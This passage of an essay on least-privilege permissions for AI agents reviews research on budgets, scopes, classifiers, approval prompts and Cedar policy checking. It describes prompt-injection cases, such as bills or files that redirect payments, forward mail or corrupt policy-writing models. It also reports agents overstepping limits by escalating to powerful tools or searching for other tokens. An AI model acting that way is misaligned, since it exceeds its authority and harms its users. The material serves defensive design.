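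Six of the 11 models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, failed most often, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one less powerful tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

The test is strict, since many people would also try something else after two tools had failed. It includes no attacker, so it is more relevant to accidents than to prompt injection. In the accident at PocketOS, for example, an agent hit a credential mismatch and searched for another token.

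Yang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Prompting:** telling the agent to prefer tools with less authority, and to retry them before using others, lowered the failure rate. The effect weakened once the lesser tools had returned errors.
- **General safety training:** teaching models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. One model's failure rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, while another's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.
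- **Training for this purpose:** examples of restrained tool use, followed by practice with rewards for finishing with the lesser tools, cut Qwen3-8B's failure rate from 64.9% to 27.0%. Its scores on general tests barely changed.

The training and test scenarios followed the same design, so the improvement might be smaller with real tools. An attacker who hijacks even a well-trained agent can use all of its authority. If the less powerful tools are enough for every task, the builder can remove the more powerful ones, but limiting access is harder when the agent occasionally needs them.

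### Splitting the work among narrow agents

Felipe Fernandez, chief technology officer at the security vendor Fortinet Federal, recommends dividing a job among several agents and giving each only the privileges its part requires (MeriTalk, 2026). In the payments example, one agent could read the bill and return the payee, account number and amount. Ordinary code could check these against the firm's records, and a second agent with access to the bank could then make the payment.

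An instruction in the bill to change the bank password would now fail, because the agent that reads bills has no access to the bank and the agent that pays never sees the bill's text. But the reading agent still has to pass the account number to the paying agent. If the firm has no record to check that number against, an attacker can put their own account number in the bill and receive the payment.

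The firm also loses some of the flexibility it wanted from an agent. A supplier might add a note at the bottom of a bill saying that last month's £40 overpayment should come off the total. The paying agent will not receive this information unless the builder has provided a field for credits. Passing along the whole note would solve this, but it would also pass along anything an attacker had written there.

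Coding agents usually hand work to one another in ordinary sentences, which weakens the division. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a sub-agent treats the main agent's instruction as if the user had written it, so a task the user never requested can look authorised. Claude Code therefore has a classifier check each task before delegation. The classifier also reviews the sub-agent's actions afterwards, in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it. If this review finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the result and passes it to the main agent, which has to decide what to do with it.

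### Lending permission for a few minutes

Temporary permission suits an agent that needs broad authority only for part of a task. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, under which an agent pays for extra authority out of a limited budget. The scheme has five parts:

- **Baseline:** the authority that the agent always holds, at no cost.
- **Envelope:** the most authority that the agent can obtain without a change of policy by its owner.
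- **Ceiling:** operations and combinations that the agent may never hold, such as deleting a repository or having all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two.
- **Lease:** a time limit on each extra permission.
- **Budget:** a stock of units that refills steadily and drains while the agent holds extra permissions. If it runs out, the agent loses all of them.

Software outside the model enforces these limits. The model sees what each permission would cost and can return one early to stop the charge. The cost per minute is

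*s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …),

with one term for each extra permission. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The multiplier *s* depends on how many of the Rule of Two's properties the session has acquired. It is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two, and the software refuses any request that would add the third. The factor *h* starts at 1 and is higher for a request that follows soon after others.

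Suppose an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline includes reading public issues, which are untrusted input, so the session starts with one property. The agent first spends six minutes reading the code, at 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute, or 9 units in total.

The agent then asks for permission to write. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so *s* rises to 3. For the new permission, *h* is about 1.22 because the agent made another request six minutes earlier. The rate becomes 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute. The agent finishes in six minutes and returns both permissions, having used about 84 units on this stage and 93 in all.

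If it had requested both permissions at the start and kept them for the 20 minutes that a write lease allows, the total would have been 3 × (1 + 3) × 20 = 240 units. Most of the reduction comes from returning the permissions early, since holding both from the start but returning them after 12 minutes would have brought the total to 144.

The scheme reduces how long the agent can write, but it doesn't remove the overlap. An injected instruction could make the agent add a back door in seconds during the six minutes of write access. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits exposure but not harm. They would forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each one.

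In the simulated attack on private repositories, the ceiling blocked the pull request and the budget stopped the hijacked agent from gaining access to a ninth repository. The owner then received a single request for access to 22 more, which would look strange during a task to summarise issues. By the time the budget ran out, however, the agent had held access to the first eight for 11 to 18 minutes each.

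Elastic least privilege is untested, and the figures in both examples are illustrative. Parkinson and colleagues don't know whether models would respond to the costs, and suggest that a model might ignore them or save units by doing the task badly. Prompting had a weak effect in Yang and colleagues' tests, which gives some reason to doubt that models would respond. The software would enforce the budget either way, but a hijacked agent could deliberately use it all up and leave the user unable to finish legitimate work.

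### Reversible actions and spending caps

An owner can give an agent broader authority if its mistakes are easy to undo. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without review in auto mode, because version control records the changes and lets the developer reverse them. This suits coding well, since somebody will inspect the files before release. The protection is weaker if a program runs an altered file before anyone inspects it, or if the reviewer misses a back door.

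A delay can make other actions reversible, as Railway now does with deletions. A firm could hold each payment to a new account for a day, although a supplier who needs the money immediately would have to wait. An email assistant could hold its messages for ten minutes, but this would help only if the user looked at them in that time.

Spending caps can reduce interruptions, but they allow some loss. If the owner of the account in the aiAuthZ test had permitted first payments of up to £50, the legitimate payment might have gone through. But attackers could then have stolen up to £50 for each new account they invented, so the owner would also have needed a limit on the total.

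A cap limits only the quantity it measures, so a spending cap doesn't stop small payments from leaking private data. In the attack on the bill, the attacker wanted the payment's reference line to contain the user's favourite food, taken from the transaction history. The food stood in for any private fact that a payment might carry. The payment was only 0.01, so a spending cap would have allowed it.

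### Asking a person to approve

Requiring human approval lets an agent keep broad authority without using it unsupervised. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates do not prove that users are careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, which Anthropic describes in the same post. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

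The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary developer. Anthropic also used the results to support its decision to make auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most permission prompts, the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Still, it is hard to attribute the decline over a session to the artificial setting alone.

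People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They surely rejected some of those plans for their quality, not their safety. Even so, it makes sense to ask users to approve a few important actions, such as a first payment to a new account, and let routine ones proceed.

A useful approval also requires information from a source other than the agent. A person who sees a request to pay £480 to an unfamiliar account can compare the account number with the one on the bill, but the attacker may have written the bill. At an event covered by MeriTalk, Dan Carroll of Dell Federal said employees should verify sensitive requests by calling back on a number they already know. The call would expose the false account number, but it takes several minutes for each new payee.

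Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In earlier tests, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls but missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had taken through excess initiative. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the content the agent has read, so injected text cannot reach it directly. For the same reason, it cannot check where a value came from. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill, the classifier receives the request and a payment that seems to match it, but nothing that shows whether the account number belongs to the supplier.

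Like other model-based defences, the classifier lowers the chance that an attack succeeds but does not reduce the worst possible loss. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Whether to use an agent at all

Organisations can avoid the problem by not giving the task to an agent. The six agencies come close to this position in their joint guidance, which advises using agents primarily for low-risk, non-sensitive work. Their advice is strongest where the task and the attack need the same authority, the damage is irreversible and the owner could not tolerate the loss, because no arrangement of permissions helps in that case.

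Least privilege is harder to apply when a modest task requires access to something valuable. An agent that summarises an inbox, for example, may be able to read links that reset the user's bank password. An organisation therefore has to judge the risk by what the agent can access as well as by its task.

US officials disagreed in October 2026 about how much supervision agents need. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step because of staff cutbacks and limited contract support. According to MeriTalk, he would rather let agents do the work and report back, under restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. He also said he would not want to give an agent his own privileges.

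The experiment with paid testers supports Rojas's doubts about checking every step, since tired reviewers catch little. His alternative works for actions that can wait for a report, such as drafting a document or sorting applications. It is less convincing for releasing personal data, because monitoring may detect a leak only after the data has gone. Phogat's insistence on involving a person makes more sense there, particularly if the agent rarely needs to send such data and each request gets proper attention.

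Developers object that tight limits remove much of an agent's value. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* argues that users cannot start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps asking for approval. Sandboxes avoid this, but Anthropic calls them high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Those customers chose to use it and may already have differed from other customers, and more pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful software.

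Industry groups made related arguments to NIST in March 2026. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, warned that rules designed for one kind of AI or context could hinder development and cause harm if applied to another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) identified significant gaps in guidance on how to grant agents access to tools. The Forum, which represents AI developers, wants to combine fixed controls with defences that use reasoning.

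It is fair to object to a blanket rule against broad access. A coding agent that works on a copy of a project, with no credentials and a review before release, can have wide freedom at little risk. Giving the same freedom to an agent that controls the company's bank account would be dangerous, however much time it saved. A firm could still let that agent prepare every payment and release small payments to registered suppliers, while an employee checks each new account number by telephone. The firm would keep most of the convenience, and new suppliers would wait a little longer for their first payment.

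## Writing down the smallest sufficient permissions

A builder can work out an agent's minimum permissions for its whole role, for one task or for one step. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for one task. A user of GitLab, a code-hosting service, tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. In GitLab, the agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box.

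### Role, task and step

Suppose the user's account covers 1,000 issues and the agent's job is to read, comment on, edit and close them. The user makes 40 requests a day, and each takes five tool calls on average. As before, a permission pairs one operation with one resource.

| Level | What the agent may do | Pairs held | Decisions about permissions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | All four operations on every issue | 4,000 | None after set-up |
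| Task | Read issue 745 and comment on it | 2 | 40 |
| Step | Read issue 745, then comment on it | 1 at a time | 200 |

Narrowing permissions from the role to the task removes 3,998 pairs. Narrowing them further to the step removes only one more and takes five times as many decisions, so in this example most of the benefit comes from writing a policy for each task.

Limiting each step's permissions matters more when different people wrote the code for different steps. *Granite* (2025) describes an automated GitHub job with three steps. One needs to read the repository and another needs to write to pull requests, but GitHub grants permissions to the whole job, so all three steps can do both. The step that lists changed files uses a third-party component, `tj-actions/changed-files`, which could therefore approve a pull request even though it never needs to. Attackers compromised this component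 in March 2025.

An agent can also ask for permissions step by step and keep each one until the task ends. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, simulated this on 23,448 artificial workflows using Google's services. When the agent took the narrowest available permission at each step, it finished with the minimum permissions for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time. So, at least with Google's permissions, an agent that asks step by step need not end up with much more access than if it had requested everything at the start.

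Task-level permissions are harder to maintain in a conversation. If the user next asks for a summary of issue 745, the agent only needs to read, and the permission to comment should lapse. But by now its context contains the issue's text, which may include an injected instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that clearing the context and writing a new policy would be secure, but the agent would forget the conversation.

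### Why there may be no single minimum

A request may not determine a single smallest sufficient policy. Suppose a user asks an agent to let the team know that a release is late. The agent could post in Slack or send an email, so a policy that permits only one of these is sufficient. Neither policy contains the other, so neither is smaller. A policy permitting both is larger than necessary, and one permitting only what the two have in common would not allow any message. Someone has to choose which of the two to use.

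The same can happen when the agent knows exactly which operations it will perform. Let *T* be the operations that a task needs, and *A*(*F*) the operations that a set of granted permissions *F* allows. The grant is sufficient if *T* ⊆ *A*(*F*). A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only a proper subset of *A*(*F*). Several grants can be minimal because services offer permissions in fixed bundles, and two bundles that both cover the task may overlap only in part.

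Xu found in Google's published tables that either of two permissions lets an agent read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service.

| Permission | Methods allowed | Methods that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

Both are minimal, so the principle of least privilege is no basis for choosing between them. An owner who mainly fears theft would choose the first, because it reaches less data, while one who fears damage would choose the second.

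Xu generated tasks from the tables and found that 29.8–33.3% of those for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, had more than one minimal grant, compared with 3.2% for Google. Real agents may meet such cases more or less often, since the tasks were based on the structure of the tables rather than on real work. The choice of grant can matter a great deal. For editing a message in Microsoft Teams, one minimal grant gives an agent access to six operations, while another gives it access to 265.

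A vendor could remove each of these ties by adding a permission that covers only what the competing bundles have in common. This would make the catalogue longer, and somebody would still have to find the right entry.

### Over-privilege in ordinary software

Parkinson and colleagues take their two figures for ordinary systems from earlier work. Microsoft published the 1% figure for cloud permissions in March 2023, in a blog post about new features in its identity products. Igibek Koishybayev and colleagues presented the 99.8% figure for over-privileged GitHub workflows at the USENIX Security conference in 2022.

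Neither figure precisely measures the gap between granted and necessary permissions. An identity may need a permission that it hasn't used, such as one for restoring a backup after a failure. A workflow with one unnecessary permission counts as over-privileged, just as one with twenty does. Microsoft also had products to sell. Still, the gap is too wide for these objections to explain most of it.

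Many developers never specify permissions. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of the workflows it analysed declared none, which leaves them with the repository's default. That can include permission to write almost everywhere. The same developers mostly avoided the most serious known mistakes. For example, only 4.7% of workflows inserted secrets unsafely. Developers seem to take care over dangers they recognise, and to omit the permissions block because the job runs without it.

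Studies of phone apps compared the permissions an app held with those its functions required. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this comparison is possible on Android because an app usually has a fixed purpose, its developer picks permissions from a list, and an analyst can read the code to see which ones it uses. A general agent has no fixed purpose and no fixed code to compare with its permissions.

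The connectors that link assistants to other services are closer to apps, because each offers a known list of functions. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the minimum their functions required, and found six connectors that requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 methods when it needed only 32. The extra methods let it change and delete mail, although the product described the connector as read-only. OpenAI and Anthropic employ security specialists, so lack of expertise cannot fully explain the excess permissions.

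### Learning from past activity

The easiest record to start from is a log of what the agent has done. Parkinson and colleagues include a periodic review of this log in their untested proposal for elastic least privilege. If the agent borrowed the same extra permission in at least a set share of its recent tasks, the software suggests adding it to the permissions the agent always holds. If the agent has not used a standing permission during the review period, the software suggests removing it, as tools for cloud accounts already do. The owner decides whether to accept each suggestion.

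A usage log can miss permissions that an agent rarely needs. If an agent files a tax return once a year and each review covers 90 days, about three in four reviews will show no use of the filing permission. Automatically removing unused permissions would then break the job every year.

Logs also record bad habits, such as the needless use of powerful tools that Yang and colleagues found. A policy based on such logs would allow those tools even though the agent doesn't need them. An attacker who hijacked the agent during the review period could influence the policy in the same way. Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat frequent use as evidence that the agent needs a permission, but not as evidence that it can safely hold that permission all the time.

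### Analysing tools and skills

A new tool has no history, but its code may show which permissions it needs. Bühler and colleagues developed AgentBound to restrict MCP tool servers on this basis. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bühler's team found that such servers often run with broad access to the computer, and proposed machine-readable rules to limit it.

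Code analysis can show that a tool opens network connections, but it can't show whether the current task requires one. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for skills, packages of written instructions and code that users install to extend an agent. One real skill tracks periods of focused work on the user's computer and charts them. It also instructs the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, along with details of the computer and the user's command history. A user who asked only for last week's chart doesn't need the agent to send any of this.

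SkillScope first maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code, and marks those that do not fit its stated purpose. It then generates requests that a user might make and tests each suspicious action in two ways:

- **Authorisation:** does the request cover this action, including the data it uses and where it sends them?
- **Necessity:** if SkillScope runs the skill again without the action, does the user still get what they asked for?

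An action that fails either test is over-privileged for that request. SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the action runs only when a request calls for it.

SkillScope scored 94.5% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, when tested on 200 hand-labelled skills. Wu and colleagues then ran it on 68,312 published skills, and it classed 6,590 (9.6%) as over-privileged. That count is less certain than the F1 score because half of the labelled skills were over-privileged, whereas most published ones seem not to be. A detector that wrongly flagged just 5% of harmless skills would raise more than 3,000 false alarms in a collection of this size.

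The rewriting cut the number of over-privileged actions by 88.6%, and the agents still completed every legitimate task in the test. The rewriting changes the skill but not the agent's credentials, so an agent hijacked by a web page could still perform the same actions without the skill if its other tools allow them.

### Choosing from a service's scopes

MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, chooses permissions from those a service already offers. Before acting, the agent submits a plan listing its calls. MiniScope looks up which OAuth scopes permit each call and weights each scope by the number of methods it allows. It then searches for the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers the whole plan.

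The search has to evaluate the calls together. Suppose a plan has two calls. One scope covers the first call and allows 10 methods, another covers the second and also allows 10, and a third covers both and allows 15. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately would add up to 20 methods, while the third scope allows 15. Overlaps like this are common. In Google Calendar, a program can get permission for 24 of the 37 methods through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

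Counting the methods each permission allows also decides cases where there is no single smallest permission. For the BigQuery task, this count would favour the `bigquery` permission, which allows 286 methods while the alternative allows 565, even though `bigquery` allows more than twice as many changes. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute another measure, but they have to know that there is a choice to make.

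MiniScope cannot stop a hijacked agent that stays within a scope. An agent with permission to send mail can send it to anyone, because MiniScope does not check arguments.

Zhu and colleagues also asked five language models to choose the scopes, and counted two kinds of error. A choice was over-privileged if it covered the plan but granted more privilege than MiniScope's choice, and infeasible if it left out something the plan needed. The three proprietary models matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time, and the two open-weight models only 20–34%.

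The proprietary models mostly erred by choosing more permission than a request needed. They rarely chose too little, except in Outlook and Outlook Calendar when a request needed several calls. Zhu and colleagues blame confusing names there, since `Mail.ReadWrite` appears to include everything in `Mail.Read` but doesn't. As requests grew more complex, the open-weight models chose too little permission much more often.

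The table shows how many methods each model's choices allowed for every one that MiniScope's allowed.

| Model | One application, one call | One application, several calls | Several applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.37 | 1.28 | 2.19 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.94 |

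An excess of 12% or even 49% is small compared with the thousands of surplus pairs that a role-wide policy can leave. Zhu and colleagues compared costs, and one minimal grant can cost more than another, so some of the choices they counted as over-privileged may have been minimal in Xu's sense. The infeasible choices are less ambiguous, because the agent could not have carried out the plan.

Newer models do better on an easier version of the problem. Xu gave six frontier models lists of sufficient grants, some minimal and some larger, and they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option on the list was no riskier than the model's choice on any of Xu's four measures and less risky on at least one. Because every option was sufficient, the test could not detect a model that would have asked for too little.

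### Deriving rules from the request

The user's request can supply limits that no scope contains, such as a recipient or an amount. Progent's generated policies work this way, and so does Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, built at Google. In one of their examples, Alice asks an agent to find unread emails about work and answer the urgent ones. Conseca's language model writes these rules:

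- The agent may send email if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address matches a pattern for `work.com`, and the subject contains "urgent".
- The agent may not delete email.

Ordinary code then checks each action against the rules.

The first rule is both too broad and too narrow. The model justified it by writing that the recipient must be on the work email list, but the pattern accepts any address at `work.com`. Unless the pattern also fixes where the address ends, it would accept `thief@work.com.example` too. The rule would also stop the agent from answering an urgent message under the subject "Server down".

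Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, 12.0 with Conseca, and none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes. Some of the losses with Conseca came from rules that were too narrow. For instance, Conseca blocked the agent from creating an empty file before writing a summary, and the agent could not find another way.

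The researchers also planted an email asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee's address. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when its only task was to sort mail into categories. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The result is encouraging, but it covers one attack in a small set of tasks that the researchers wrote themselves.

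PAuth goes further and derives the exact call a service should expect. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that no catalogue of scopes could express every combination of recipient and amount, particularly when the amount depends on something the agent has yet to look up. Its example is a request to pay a quarter of the user's Citibank balance from an account at Chase.

Under PAuth, Chase receives the user's request and uses a language model to turn it into a formula that permits a transfer from the user to Citibank of the balance divided by four. Citibank signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot alter the figure. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citibank. It refuses to pay $101, or $100 to anyone else, unless the user approves.

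In a benchmark that its developers built on AgentDojo, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 malicious calls. These results depend on the strong assumptions that the request is unambiguous, the user has reviewed it carefully, and each service's model translates it correctly. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, which an agent could reduce by reading its interpretation back to the user.

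PAuth leaves out many of the hardest requests. It can identify the exact set of permitted calls because the user has already described it, but nobody can derive a single formula from a request like "let the team know the release is late". Each service also has to adopt PAuth, which an agent's owner cannot arrange.

AgenTRIM, which Surapani and colleagues include in their review, limits which tools the agent can use at each step. It needs fewer details from the user than PAuth does, but removing tools does not correct a wrong payee passed to a tool the agent can still use.

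The table compares where the four methods get their information and how they are likely to fail.

| Method | Input | Output | Too broad when | Too narrow when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past activity | Logs of earlier tasks | Permissions to add or remove | The log includes bad habits or attacks | A legitimate need is rare or new |
| Code analysis | A tool's or skill's code and instructions | Access rules, or a rewritten skill | Another part of the agent can do the same thing | The analysis misjudges a necessary action |
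| Scope hierarchy | The agent's plan and the service's tables | OAuth scopes | The service offers only large bundles | The plan changes during the task |
| User's request | The request and selected context | Rules for calls and their arguments | The request leaves details open | The agent needs a step that nobody foresaw |

Because these methods use different information, a builder can combine them. An analysis of the tool's code could set an outer limit, and rules from the request could tighten it for each task. A call would then have to pass both checks. This narrows what an attacker can do, but the agent would wrongly stop whenever either check blocked a legitimate call.

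### Who writes the policy

An app's developer knows what the app is for, chooses its permissions once and can test the result on behalf of many users. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent may have no such developer, only a user who has typed a sentence. That user knows what they want but may never have heard of a permission scope. Developers on GitHub know far more about permissions and still mostly leave them out, which suggests that asking ordinary users to write policies would fail.

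With MiniScope, users decide whether to approve a policy that software has calculated. They can allow a permission once, for the session or always, or refuse it. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to answer an email about next week's event. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope then requests the user's approval for full access to Gmail for sending and deleting.

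MiniScope correctly calculates the smallest set of permissions for the plan it received, but the hijacked agent wrote that plan, so those permissions let the attack succeed. Stopping it then depends on the user questioning why a reply requires permission to delete. Most of the paid testers in the experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so there is little reason to rely on users to catch this.

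How often MiniScope would interrupt people is also uncertain. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation in 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Users who choose "Always allow" every time soon stop seeing prompts, and their agents then hold a role-wide policy.

Xu recommends showing the person who approves a grant all the minimal alternatives. An administrator could use that information, but most users could not choose between 286 methods and 565. They could probably say whether they would rather let the agent see more or change more, if the software presented the choice that way.

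It seems sensible to give each decision to whoever has the relevant knowledge. Services can define narrow permissions, and an administrator or the agent's vendor can set a limit that applies to every task. The user can supply the facts of the task, such as the payee and the amount. A model can turn those facts into rules within the limit, where its mistakes can do less damage. People who install an agent at home have no administrator, so they depend most on the vendor's default settings, and they are also the least able to correct them.

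### What a policy-writing model may read

A model that writes policies is open to prompt injection. Ordinary code will enforce its rules exactly, including any that an attacker has caused the model to write. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Conseca's guarantees rest on an unproven assumption that the policy-writing model is safe.

Conseca protects that model by showing it only context the developer has chosen to trust, which excludes the email bodies and file contents the agent works with. However, the prototype trusts email addresses, file names and tool documentation, and outsiders can sometimes put text in those too.

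| Input | What it adds to the policy | How an attacker's text could get in |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | The purpose of the task | The user pastes in part of a web page or email |
| Tool documentation | The calls that are possible | A tool's publisher writes it |
| Email addresses | Named recipients instead of a whole domain | A sender registers a long address containing words |
| File names | Named files instead of a whole folder | A saved attachment keeps the name its sender chose |
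| Message and file contents | Payees, amounts and instructions | Anyone who can write to the user controls them |

Suppose an attacker sends the user an attachment, having written in its filename that the current task requires permission to email any recipient, and the user saves it. If the model accepts this claim, it may write a rule that permits email to anyone. The attacker still needs a second injection to hijack the agent, but the policy will no longer stop the agent from emailing the user's files to anyone.

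Removing an input closes that route but makes the policy less precise. Tsai and Bagdasarian describe a model that can limit email to `myteam@work.com` because it knows the team's address. Without the list of addresses, it has to allow everyone at `work.com`. With even less context, it may have to allow all email or forbid it. A developer who trusts addresses only from a domain that the company monitors keeps most of the precision at a modest risk.

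When the user asks the agent to carry out whatever tasks are in the manager's email, no choice of trusted context helps. The model writing the policy has to guess which actions to permit unless it reads the email, and then anyone who can forge or alter that message can influence the policy.

Timing also protects the permissions, as it does for Progent's first policy. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a system for coding agents that predicts what a task will need and sets a ceiling on the agent's authority before the agent has seen any repository text or tool output. The agent can later give some of this authority to sub-agents, which are bound by the same ceiling. If the prediction was too low, for example because the cause of a failing build is in a second repository, the ceiling interferes with legitimate work. Someone then has to approve a higher ceiling, and by then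 the agent requesting it has read the untrusted text.

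## Checking that the limits hold

After writing a policy, the owner still has to find out whether it will restrain a hijacked agent. This takes four separate checks, and the invoice agent could fail any of them.

| Question | How the invoice agent could fail |
|---|---|
| Does the policy match what its owner meant? | The owner meant to allow two suppliers, but a later rule about refunds lets the agent pay anyone |
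| Does every action pass the enforcement point? | A browser tool is already logged in to the bank |
| Do the credentials match the policy? | The bank credential can also change the account's password |
| Are the permitted actions harmless together? | Forty payments of £480 each comply with the policy |

A good answer to one question does not settle the others. Even if the owner proves that the policy permits payments to only two suppliers, an attacker could still use the browser.

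### Searching for a counterexample

AWS designed its policy language, Cedar, so that software could analyse policies written in it. A request succeeds only if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. The invoice agent's payment rules might look like this:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"invoices", action == Action::"send_money", resource)
when { ["HALDEN-PRINT", "NORTHGATE-POWER"].contains(context.recipient) };

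forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_money", resource)
when { context.amount > 500 };
```

A few months later, an employee adds a rule so that the agent can refund customers:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"invoices", action == Action::"send_money", resource)
when { context.purpose == "refund" && context.amount <= 20 };
```

The owner wants to be sure that no call pays an account outside the list. Somebody could try a hundred sample payments and never think of a refund to a stranger. A solver instead treats the recipient *r*, the amount *a* and the purpose *u* as unknowns. If *L* is the list of suppliers, the three rules together permit a payment when

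(*r* ∈ *L* or (*u* = refund and *a* ≤ 20)) and *a* ≤ 500.

The solver adds the opposite of the property, *r* ∉ *L*, and looks for values that satisfy everything at once. The conditions reduce to

*r* ∉ *L*, *u* = refund, *a* ≤ 20.

Many values fit, and the solver returns one of them, such as a £20 refund to an unknown account. It could also return a payment of −£5, because Cedar allows negative integers. The owner would then learn that no rule requires a positive amount.

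Without the refund rule, the recipient would have to be both on the list and off it, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This proves the property for every possible request, which testing sample payments could not do, however many were tried.

The owner can also write the property as a second policy that permits payments only to recipients on the list, then check whether the first policy ever permits anything the second doesn't. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* (June 2025) presents a free tool for comparing policies this way. In its example, a developer splits one rule for a photo-sharing app into three that look equivalent. The tool shows that the new version permits less, because the separate rule that blocks access to private photos also blocks the people who own them.

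### Why the solver can always answer

The safety question in access control is whether any sequence of commands can give a right to someone who should not have it. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in 1976 that no program can answer this question for every system in a general model. The model consists of a table of who holds which rights and a set of commands that can change the table, for example by creating a file or granting someone a right.

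"Protection in Operating Systems" (1976) showed that commands for changing access rights can imitate any computer program, with a right leaking exactly when the program halts. No general method can decide whether a program halts, so none can decide whether a right can leak. The question can be decided for some restricted systems, including those in which each command makes only one elementary change.

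Cedar's analysis avoids the problem partly by covering only what a fixed set of rules permits, which is easier than working out how the rules might change. The language is also deliberately limited. For example, it has no loops.

*Cedar* (2024) describes a remaining difficulty with groups that contain other groups. The solver must ignore impossible arrangements, such as team A belonging to team B while B belongs to A. Stating this rule for every possible team would make the analysis undecidable. But a policy refers to only a limited number of teams, so the software states the rule only for those. The analysis is then sound (any property it proves holds for every request) and complete (every counterexample it reports is real).

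If an agent can edit its own policy, create accounts or change who may open a document, a proof about the current rules may not cover what it can do five calls later. The owner can keep the proof valid by denying the agent every operation that alters permissions. Progent's requirement that somebody approve each expansion of the agent's permissions has a similar effect.

### What the proof takes for granted

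The proof about the invoice agent concerns the text of the rules. It protects the firm's money only if several other things are true:

- The tool does no more than its name suggests. If `send_money` can also change the account's password, the proof does not cover that.
- The name `HALDEN-PRINT` leads to Halden Print's account. An agent that can edit the firm's address book could replace the account number and then make a payment that satisfies the policy.
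- Someone other than the agent supplies the facts. If the model fills in `purpose`, a hijacked agent can describe any payment as a refund.
- The rules run without errors. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a rule that produces an error, so a `forbid` rule that cannot read the amount blocks nothing. Cedar's validator catches most such errors beforehand.
- The agent has no other route to the bank.

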